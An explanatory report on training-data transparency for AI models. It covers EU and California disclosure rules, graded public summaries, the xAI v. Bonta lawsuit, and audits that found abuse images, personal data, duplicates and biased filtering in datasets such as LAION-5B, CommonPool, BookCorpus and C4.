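Accurate disclosures may still change nothing, for three reasons. Readers may not understand them, as happens with American home loans, where borrowers face 50 different disclosure forms. There may be no better product to switch to, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. And companies may adapt to the rule without serving its purpose. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. A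 developer could similarly publish a true disclosure from which readers could predict nothing, by naming thousands of sources or stating that its data "may include" every category the law mentions.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even much more detailed summaries would be inadequate, because they list what a dataset contains but not why. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, and outsiders don't know how those crawlers select pages. Research on other crawlers has found that the selection can favor older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A critic would want to challenge the rule that produced such an imbalance, but a company could report the number of pages in each language without disclosing that rule.

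Orr also objects to how people write documentation. Developers build datasets through improvised decisions, many of which they later revise, and then describe the process as an orderly series of steps. Readers can't see that the developers had choices, so the decisions look like facts about the data. This can hide disputes about values. In the dementia example, a note saying that raters "followed the harmlessness guidelines" would leave out any argument the company had about whether other drivers counted.

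Part of Orr's complaint is about the laws rather than documentation itself. Companies filling in datasheets and data statements are asked for their reasons, although neither format can guarantee that the stated reasons are the real ones. Dated records, such as successive drafts of the rater instructions, would be more convincing than an explanation written afterwards and would show what the company considered and rejected.

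Defenders accept much of the argument about power and reply that it calls for better-designed disclosure. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) advise companies to work out who will read a document and what decisions it will inform before writing it. Their example is Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, which help governments, security teams and other developers recognize similar threats. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it, so both have an interest in the practice. Their example also suggests why disclosure is harder for values. A security team that reads about an attack knows how to respond and has the authority to do so, but nobody has an equivalent job when a model turns out to be too deferential.

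Shen and colleagues also want to keep disclosure. They recommend that each rule have one clear goal, that companies report in a common format, and that laws support intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret the results for everyone else. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) gives a reason to think intermediaries could be enough. Accountability requires someone who can see what happened and someone who can impose a penalty, but they don't have to be the same person. An auditor with no authority can help hold a developer to account by reporting to a regulator that can impose penalties, even if the regulator has never looked at a dataset.

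Copyright shows how such a chain might work, because authors already have rights that courts enforce. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asks the British government to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government replied in August 2026 that greater transparency "can help right holders assert their rights", but it promised only to look at best practice. Courts cannot enforce a complaint about a model's values if it rests on no legal right. *Transparent to whom* concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable "without a critical audience", and for such complaints that audience may be the only enforcer.

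### Where the views part

Critics differ on which of the five conditions metadata fails to meet. Dataset auditors argue that outsiders cannot check a description without the data. They also doubt that it will be true in the way that matters, since an honest author can leave out whatever they never looked for. Cen and Alur argue that a description is not predictive, and would say the same of the data. Ananny and Crawford argue that people with no power over the developer cannot use it. Orr agrees with them and adds that companies do not publish their reasons, which a critic would need most. Shen and colleagues describe three gaps that involve four of the conditions. The specification gap concerns what developers publish, the enforcement gap concerns whether it is true and whether anyone can check it, and the impact gap concerns whether anyone can use it.

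Each objection calls for a different remedy. If the dataset auditors are right, the company in the dementia example should release its preference data. If Cen and Alur are right, the daughter would learn more about the model by questioning it than from the data, although the data could still help her demand reasons from the company. If Ananny and Crawford are right, the company could ignore her even if she had the data, the model and a correct prediction of its next answer.

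## How much developers publish, and why some refuse

Publication is the easiest of the five conditions to measure, because researchers can count documents and grade them. Until recently almost all documentation was voluntary, and developers often skipped it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite an analysis by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 model pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Only 44.2% of the models had a model card, and the cards mostly did not follow the established guidelines on structure and content. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so the count includes hobbyists' experiments as well as major releases.

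### What the largest developers volunteer

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives 13 companies with well-known models a score out of 100 for what each discloses about its flagship. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest since the index began in 2023, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. The researchers suspect that the major American companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see little to gain from a very good one.

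The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the methods changed. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. They also rewrote the indicators and scored some companies for the first time. But some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

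Twenty of the new indicators concern data. Twelve cover how the company acquired it, three cover processing, and five cover properties such as its size and mix of languages. For each way of acquiring data, such as licensing it or paying people to write it, a company has to name its top five sources. One indicator covers instructions to data workers, which neither the EU nor California requires companies to publish.

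Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with computing power, how people use the models and the effects of that use. Companies that release their models' weights did not reliably disclose more. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Auditors can therefore download a model and test it as much as they like, yet know little about how its developer trained it.

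### The EU template and its first results

The AI Act's duty to publish a summary of training content took effect for new models on August 2, 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027. A week before the duty began, the European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which it described as "a common minimal baseline".

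The template is a six-page form. Providers first identify themselves and the model, and report what kinds of data they used and roughly how much. They then describe their sources under six headings: public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else. In the last part, they describe what they do to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

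Blankvoort and colleagues turned this form into 242 questions. They scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted the scores by importance, and averaged them into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). One evaluator scored each document and a second checked the scores.

In January 2026, five months after the duty began, they could find only four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. They looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They also graded a similar document that Microsoft had posted for its Phi-4 model without calling it a public summary.

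The Swiss summary, for the Apertus family of models, had an entry in every field, including "not applicable" where appropriate. It scored 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33.3% for transparency and 24.5% for usefulness. Where the form has a yes-or-no question about the use of public data, Microsoft wrote "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it had until August 2027 to publish a summary, and the document may not have been meant as one.

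A high grade means a provider filled in the form well. Bria AI got a B+ and an A even though it disclosed relatively little, because it trained only on licensed data and the template requires few details about such data. The graders had only the documents, so they could spot an evasive or inconsistent answer but not a well-written false one.

### After enforcement began

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on August 2, 2026. Google dated its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family July 2, and OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-5.2 July 30. On August 7, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a large increase in published summaries since January. The lab is at Trinity College Dublin, and Blankvoort and Pandit work there. Its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with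 46 models still missing one.

The threat of fines probably explains most of this growth, since the template had been available for a year and the largest companies had published nothing by January. All six now have summaries on the list, but none of the graded ones scores above C+ for transparency or usefulness.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
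| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The number of missing summaries is less certain than the grades. The lab calls its list preliminary, and the law does not always require a separate summary for each variant of a model. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is built on Luna and the two are similar enough, one summary may cover both.

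In August, the AI Accountability Lab found the same faults in many of the summaries. Providers named Common Crawl but not the dated releases they had used, so nobody could look up the pages. No provider named the websites it had crawled, although the form has a field for them. Many used noncommittal wording. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Some summaries were very hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation.

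### One summary in detail

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on September 2, a month into enforcement, is an example of a C+ summary. The form has three size ranges for each type of data, and OpenAI ticked the highest for each: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These ranges have no upper limit, so OpenAI would have ticked the same boxes for a model with ten times as much data.

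OpenAI named only one dataset, Common Crawl. The form required the most relevant domain names OpenAI had crawled, but the company listed kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". It described private data from third parties as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts". For the yes-or-no question about commercial licenses from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked a third box, "Other", and wrote that its broad partnerships may include access to content.

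Some answers are more specific. OpenAI disclosed that it uses conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, and that it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It said its web crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The start date is puzzling because OpenAI was founded in 2015 and told Californians that it started collecting data in about 2018. It may have counted the age of older web archives, but readers cannot tell.

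### California's twelve topics

California chose a list of topics instead of a form. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the drafters of AB 2013 wanted to help consumers and the wider public identify risks from AI and reduce them. Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to post a summary on their own websites before they release a system to Californians or substantially change one. The duty reaches back to systems released since January 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the law's 12 topics:

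- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are enough
- the types of data points
- whether the data is protected by intellectual property rights or is entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
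- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers these topics for all of the company's systems in about 270 words. It lists public data, data from partners, synthetic data, and information from "users or human trainers and researchers". OpenAI gave the size of its datasets as "trillions of tokens" and wrote that it processes them with "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. A reader could not use any of this to tell OpenAI's data from that of another large developer.

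Anthropic and xAI also published summaries. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared OpenAI's with Anthropic's and found that neither names a specific dataset. xAI's summary also lists broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Tyler Johnston suspected that a chatbot had written Anthropic's summary, citing stylistic evidence such as its heavy use of headings and of bullet points with bold labels. Style is weak evidence of who wrote it, and a chatbot can draft an accurate summary.

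Goodwin observed that many developers had been waiting for the leading companies to publish and would probably model their own disclosures on these early summaries. The law doesn't define how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, so the shortest version that goes unchallenged could become the standard.

### What the forms leave out about values

An auditor of values would want to know what the raters judged, what the company told them, and how it used their judgments. The EU template has no field for any of this. A provider can get an A+ while mentioning preference data only as an item under "other sources". The European Commission received over 430 responses to its consultation on the template, according to its *General FAQ*. But it settled the final version in private, as Blankvoort and colleagues complain, so outsiders can't learn why it included some fields and left out others.

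For datasets with labels, California's law defines "types of data points" as the types of labels used, according to the text of section 3111 kept by AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. *AI Models and Training Data*, a disclosure from the writing software company QuillBot, includes a question about types of data points "such as labels or other characteristics". OpenAI's California summary doesn't mention labels, although its reference to human trainers suggests that people may have judged answers.

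| Information | EU template | AB 2013 | What OpenAI published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names of datasets | Large public ones | Sources or owners | Common Crawl, in the EU summary only |
| Websites crawled | Most relevant domain names | Sources or owners | Kinds of site, without names |
| Types of labels | No field | Required where data has labels | Nothing |
| Instructions to raters | No field | Not a listed topic | Nothing |
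| Purpose of filtering | Copyright and illegal content | Whether and why the developer processed the data | "Quality and safety"; "performance and accuracy" |
| Models that generated synthetic data | Required | Only whether synthetic data was used | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialized models |

Even if the company in the dementia example filled in both forms conscientiously, the daughter would learn less from them than from the record itself. The EU summary would cover the pair of answers only in a sentence about data from vendors. In California, the company would have to list "harmless" among its label types. An outsider would then know that the company trained on judgments about harm, but not what the raters took harm to mean or how they took other drivers into account.

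The template also requires providers to state whether they trained on users' interactions, but not whether those interactions include the ratings users give to answers. These ratings are preference labels from millions of unpaid raters. OpenAI's phrase "filtered for quality and safety" reveals little, because the company did not explain what it counted as safe.

For an auditor of values, the field on synthetic data may be the most useful part of the EU form. A developer that took its "chosen" answers from another company's model, as Olmo 3's developers did from Qwen, would have to name that model if the model was on the market. An auditor could then test the older model and look for the same habits in the new one. The older model's results would suggest what to test but wouldn't establish what the new model had learned. The form also has an optional comments field, which SpeakLeash used to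 describe the regions and languages behind its Polish data. A company could publish its rater instructions there.

### xAI v. Bonta

The main legal challenge to these duties comes from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which develops the chatbot Grok. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013's first deadline. xAI wrote in its complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It argued that the law takes its trade secrets, forces it to speak and is too vague.

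The trade secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the company wanted to protect its sources, the size of its datasets, the types of data, and how they serve the model's purpose. xAI later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for an unusual source that competitors have overlooked, but much less so for a statement that a model trained on public web pages.

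*xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) finds that the law's timing is one point in xAI's favor. Whether a disclosure law takes property depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect secrecy when it created the information. AB 2013 became law in September 2024 but covers models released from January 2022. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty. If the attorney general accepts those summaries, xAI would have to explain why publishing its own would do it more harm.

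District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) recounts that he accepted that details of datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets. But he thought xAI's claim was unlikely to succeed as written because the company had argued in generalities. A company that identifies a particular secret the law would expose could still bring a stronger case.

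The parties disagree about how strictly the court should review the law on xAI's free-speech claim. Under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision, the government can fairly easily require a business to publish "purely factual and non-controversial" information. California argues that the summaries qualify because they contain ordinary facts about a product. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state would need a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech. He saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" for xAI, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires more than a possibility.

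The dispute over bias is the part of the case most directly relevant to values. California told the appeals court that the summaries help people compare systems and identify possible sources of their biases or limitations. xAI has suggested that concern about bias partly motivated the law, which would make the required speech politically controversial and take it outside *Zauderer*. Sokhansanj replies that the statute requires reporting only on sources and technical characteristics, not on bias.

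That defense may work in court, but it makes the law less useful for auditing values. A statute that required companies to publish what they tell raters about religion, elections or abortion would give auditors much more evidence, but it would also be easier to attack as compelled speech on controversial subjects. A state could answer that the text of an instruction is a fact, even if its subject is controversial. The court in xAI's case does not have to decide that question, because AB 2013 does not list rater instructions.

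California's lawyers also argue both that the summaries are too general to expose any specific secret and that they contain enough to inform the public. These claims are in tension, but a summary could satisfy both. For example, a company could publish the share of its text in each language without naming the sites it came from. OpenAI's 270-word summary is much more general than that, and it would be hard to use as evidence that the law reveals where bias comes from.

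xAI's vagueness claim exploits the same uncertainty. The law lists 12 topics but adds that a summary is not limited to them, so a developer can't be sure when it has written enough. When the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by November 28, and the duty to disclose remains in force. It is considering only temporary relief, so a ruling would not settle the constitutional claims.

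A ruling could still reach well beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear it could threaten other transparency laws, including ones not yet written. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting California, which argues that courts should review laws less strictly when they help accurate information about commercial products circulate.

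### Other reasons to hold back

xAI is unusual in suing, but other developers also resist detail. In December 2025 Mark Gray, who handles copyright policy for OpenAI, urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. As Wu (2025), in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*, reports, he pointed to agreements with news organizations such as the Associated Press as a sign that the industry was already cooperating. A deal with one publisher does not help an author who has no deal and wants to know whether to ask for one.

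Fear of copyright claims may explain the omissions in the EU summaries. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no summary mentioned a data source then involved in litigation over AI training. Reddit, for example, had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and Anthropic's summaries gave no information about which domains it had scraped. The omissions don't prove a motive, since providers that faced no such lawsuit also left out the domains they had scraped.

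In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the EU's requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* instead attributes the delay in publishing to a "game of chicken" in which each provider waited for another to publish the first complete summary. The burst of publication around the enforcement date fits this explanation better, though companies with real questions might also have waited until the deadline to publish. Small organizations with far fewer lawyers had completed the same form months earlier.

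The Commission has since begun to use its powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that its first demands to leading developers covered cybersecurity, safety and respect for copyright. Such demands could lead developers to publish the missing domain names, because the template already requires them.

It would not make rater instructions public. The legal objections to releasing those differ somewhat from the ones developers have raised so far. Copyright is a minor concern, because a company usually writes its own instructions or pays someone to write them. Secrecy matters more, since a rival could copy the instructions more cheaply than it could collect a web crawl. But neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish rater instructions, so no developer has had to defend keeping them private.

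## Whether the documentation of datasets matches what they contain

A developer can publish a long description of its data and still unintentionally mislead readers. The description may omit something in the dataset, so readers don't know to ask about it, or a label attached to the data may be wrong, and readers have little reason to doubt it. Researchers have found both failures, mostly in public datasets of images, books and web pages, because outsiders can inspect these. Preference labels also contain errors, but companies rarely release the labels.

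### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B had unusually full documentation. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) answered the datasheet format's questions one by one. They reported that the dataset held 5.85 billion image-text pairs and that their detector had flagged 3% of the images as sexual. They acknowledged racist and abusive content, which they had kept for safety researchers to study. To filter out illegal images, they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image. They warned that automatic filters were "far from perfect", recommended the dataset only for academic research, and asked users to report anything the filters had missed.

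David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began looking in September 2023, after someone reported suspicious images to the observatory. He could not browse the pictures himself, because the law does not allow researchers to search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), he therefore relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.

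Thiel said in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) that the first sample produced no matches. PhotoDNA accepts five queries a second by default, so checking every link in LAION-5B would have taken about 37 years. Thiel used LAION's metadata to narrow the search, starting with the images that LAION's classifier scored as most likely to be sexual. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports 27 matches in the first segment of the dataset's multilingual part. Thiel then looked for images whose numerical representations resembled those of confirmed matches, which gave him hundreds of thousands more to scan. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, checked the matches where it could.

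Thiel found 3,226 suspected child abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links he tested were already dead, so models trained earlier may have learned from images that nobody can now check. His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

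LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023. In its statement, LAION (2023) said it had used "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content before release. Thiel thought those filters were badly chosen. They compared images with a list of unwanted terms, including "underaged", a legal concept that an image model is unlikely to recognize. He said LAION could have removed every known abuse image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child safety organization.

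LAION consulted child protection groups before it released a cleaned version of the dataset in August 2024. LAION (2024) compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from groups in Britain and Canada, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported. If it had removed only these, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to extract a list of links to abuse images. The new version also omits tens of millions of other image-text pairs, which hides the illegal links among legal ones.

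LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, and says its count refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links. But a list of fingerprints can only identify images that somebody has already reported, so the bound applies only to known material. Thiel's higher guess about the total could still be right.

### NudeNet and CommonPool

In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found similar images in NudeNet, a much smaller dataset that researchers use to develop programs that detect nudity. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. The charity's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images known or suspected to show abuse or other harmful treatment of minors. More than 120 of them show victims who had already been identified or were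 otherwise known. The charity combined image matching with manual review and did not search for abuse material it had no record of, so the total is also a minimum.

NudeNet had been available to download from Academic Torrents since June 2019. The site stopped offering the identified images after the charity sent a removal notice. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. The charity looked at 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. Researchers who used only the classifier had no need to open the dataset, and a description of their own data would not have covered NudeNet's contents.

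The datasheet for DataComp CommonPool warned more directly that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". CommonPool, released in April 2023, is a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that its curators drew from Common Crawl. Their download program blurs faces unless the user turns blurring off.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) used existing techniques for detecting personal information and found credit card and passport numbers. They estimated that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés and that at least 100 million contain real faces that the blurring tool missed.

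The curators had published the results of their tests, in which the face detector found 90.5% of faces. At that rate, about 95 million faces would remain visible in a dataset containing a billion. A careful reader could have predicted failures on that scale, but only if they knew roughly how many faces the dataset contained. The warning about sensitive data was even less informative, because it would have applied equally to a dataset with a few stray email addresses.

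Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times by the time of the audit, including half a million times in October 2024. People who appear in the datasets can ask for removal, but they first have to discover that they are in them. LAION-5B had the same problem. When someone found their own medical records through it, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Hong and colleagues concluded that opt-outs and cleaning tools are not enough, and asked policymakers to reconsider the exemptions for "publicly available" information in American state privacy laws.

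### How an honest author can miss rare material

Suppose a fraction *p* of a dataset consists of some kind of material, and its author examines *n* items at random. Each item has a probability of 1 − *p* of being something else, so the chance that all *n* are something else is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one example is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 1,008 confirmed images in LAION-5B make up about one in 5.8 million of its 5.85 billion images. An author who examined a million random images would have a 16% chance of seeing at least one of them. If the true number were five times the confirmed count, the chance would be 58%. Examining a million images at one per second would take more than eleven days without a break.

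When *p* is small, the author needs a sample of about 3/*p* items for a 95% chance of finding at least one example. The other image audits show how much this varies.

| Material | Count | Share of dataset | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B | 1,008 of 5.85 billion | 1 in 5.8 million | 17 million |
| Images of résumés in CommonPool | 136,000 of 12.8 billion | 1 in 94,000 | 280,000 |
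| Known or suspected abuse images in NudeNet | 680 of 700,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Images with unblurred faces in CommonPool | 100 million of 12.8 billion | 1 in 128 | 380 |

Even a conscientious reader documenting LAION-5B could easily have missed the abuse images. There is no such excuse for missing the unblurred faces, since one person could check 380 images in an afternoon. The NudeNet images were also common enough to appear in a modest sample, but the formula holds only if the reader recognizes what they see, and a person's age is often unclear in a photograph.

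Reading random samples is also a poor way to search when better information is available. LAION's classifier gave most of the identified abuse images a score above 0.95, and only about 176 million pairs in the dataset scored above 0.45. If nine-tenths of the confirmed images were among those 176 million pairs, a random sample of a million of them would contain about five confirmed images on average, and the chance that it contained none would be under 1%. The confirmed images may be concentrated at high scores partly because Thiel looked there first. Although the "unsafe" label did not separate legal pornography from evidence of a crime, the published scores greatly narrowed the search, and Thiel said they had been helpful.

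An auditor of values usually has no list of known examples to check a dataset against. Child protection groups keep such lists for abuse images, but nobody keeps one for texts that teach contempt for disabled people or excessive respect for authority. The auditor would have to decide what counts as an example and then find examples, perhaps with a classifier that makes mistakes.

### True statements about BookCorpus and C4

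BookCorpus helped train Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models. Its makers described it in a paragraph and six statistics, saying it contained 11,038 free books "written by yet unpublished authors". Bandy and Vincent wrote the first datasheet for BookCorpus in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021). The makers no longer distributed the dataset, but a security flaw in their website let Bandy and Vincent download it.

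The total word and sentence counts matched the published statistics exactly, so the files were probably the original dataset or very close to it. But the published figure of 11,038 books was a count of files, which contained at most 7,185 different books. The makers had sorted the files into folders by genre, and 2,930 books appeared more than once, six of them five times. Another 98 files were empty. The makers said they had included only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter.

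Many of the books were free to read but not free to redistribute. One copyright notice, which forbade passing the book on even for noncommercial purposes, appeared 111 times. At least 406 of the books now cost money. The makers published no correction, and on their website they tell visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords, the self-publishing site the books came from.

The duplicates affect what a model learns, because a book that appears five times has more influence on training than one that appears once. They also make the published counts misleading, since a reader would take the 2,865 romance novels the makers reported for 2,865 different stories. Bandy and Vincent found that 26% of the files were romances, compared with 16% of the books on Smashwords in 2021. They worried that a model might reproduce sexual content and gender stereotypes from such novels in settings where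 nobody expects them, but did not test for this.

C4, a set of web pages that Google built from one month of Common Crawl, had better documentation. Google's researchers published the rules they had used to clean the text and the code for applying them. But running the code cost thousands of dollars, so few people could inspect the result. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released a copy that anyone could download, along with two less filtered versions, and searched all three.

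"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" found several things in C4 that a reader of the dataset's filtering rules would not have guessed. The largest single source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require applications in other languages, and Google had probably translated most of these by machine. About 51% of the pages came from servers in the United States. Servers in India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, supplied 3.4% as many pages as those in the United States. C4 also contained answers to public tests of language models, including about a quarter of the reference answers for one summarization test. A model trained on C4 could do well on that test by memorizing the answers.

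The most important finding for values concerns a rule Google had disclosed, which removed every page containing any word from a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by subject and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The rule was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic identities. In a sample checked by hand, 36% of the removed pages that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

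The word filter also removed pages in some varieties of English far more often than pages in others. Dodge and colleagues used a program to estimate the dialect of each page, and compared the dataset with and without the filter.

| Estimated variety of English | Pages removed by the word filter |
| --- | --- |
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

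These percentages are approximate because the program learned dialects from tweets and census data and can mislabel web pages, but moderate errors would probably not eliminate a gap this large. A reader of the word list might have predicted the direction of the effect, since the list includes slurs that some groups use among themselves in a friendly way. Estimating the size of the effect would have required both the pages the filter kept and the pages it removed.

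The BookCorpus and C4 audits suggest that a dataset summary should report the effects of its rules as well as the rules themselves. Google could have added one line to its documentation giving the share of pages removed in each dialect. Dodge and colleagues recommend this kind of reporting and think dataset makers should describe the text they excluded as well as the text they kept. They also advise against using word lists as filters at all, because offensive texts often contain no offensive words and many harmless texts do.

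### Licenses and languages

Wrong labels are easiest to show for licenses, because an auditor can compare the label with the creator's original terms. The Data Provenance Initiative did this for the fine-tuning datasets it traced. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no license specified, and more than half of the existing license labels were wrong. Checking the original sources reduced the share with no specified license to about 30%. The correct licenses were often more restrictive than the ones on the sites, so a developer who trusted a site could have unknowingly broken a creator's terms.

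Even an accurate license can give the wrong impression of how a dataset should be used. CommonPool and LAION-5B have licenses that allow commercial use, but their curators said people should use the datasets only for research. The licenses cover the tables of links and descriptions, not the images, which the curators don't own. LAION's datasheet says that people should "under no circumstance" put a model trained on the unfiltered data into production. The makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have disclosed that they trained on parts of LAION's datasets.

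Language labels are harder to check because the auditor has to be able to read the language. *Quality at a Glance*, by Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, examined five large public collections of multilingual web text. As Dodge and colleagues recount, 51 volunteers who together spoke 70 languages checked 205 datasets, each for one language or language pair. They judged whether the text was in the labeled language and whether it was of good quality. At least 15 datasets contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable.

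The worst errors were in languages with little text online. This is partly because when a language-identification program sorts billions of English pages, even a tiny error rate can put more mislabeled pages in a small language's folder than there are real pages in that language. A company could honestly list such a language in its public summary even though its model had seen almost no real text from the people who speak it. The list would not be evidence that the model had learned those people's customs and opinions.

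### Categories that classifiers assign

Essential AI labeled the pages of Essential-Web with a small language model trained to imitate a much larger one. It reported that the small model's agreement with other annotators was within 3% of the larger model's. This shows that Essential AI lost little by using the smaller model, but not how often the labels are wrong, because the larger model can also be wrong and a model trained to imitate it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

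Agreement also means different things for different categories. Annotators can usually settle whether a page is about algebra by reading it, but deciding whether it shows deep reasoning takes judgment, and two models may agree because they learned similar habits from similar text. High agreement on such a category shows that the labels are consistent, but a reader may still disagree with the standard behind them.

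Even a very accurate classifier can greatly overstate how common a rare category is. Suppose one page in a thousand praises political violence, and a classifier correctly labels 99% of the pages that do and 99% of those that don't. Among a million pages, it would correctly flag 990 of the 1,000 that praise violence and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 that don't. Only about 9% of the flagged pages would deserve the label, and a summary based on the classifier would give the share as 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

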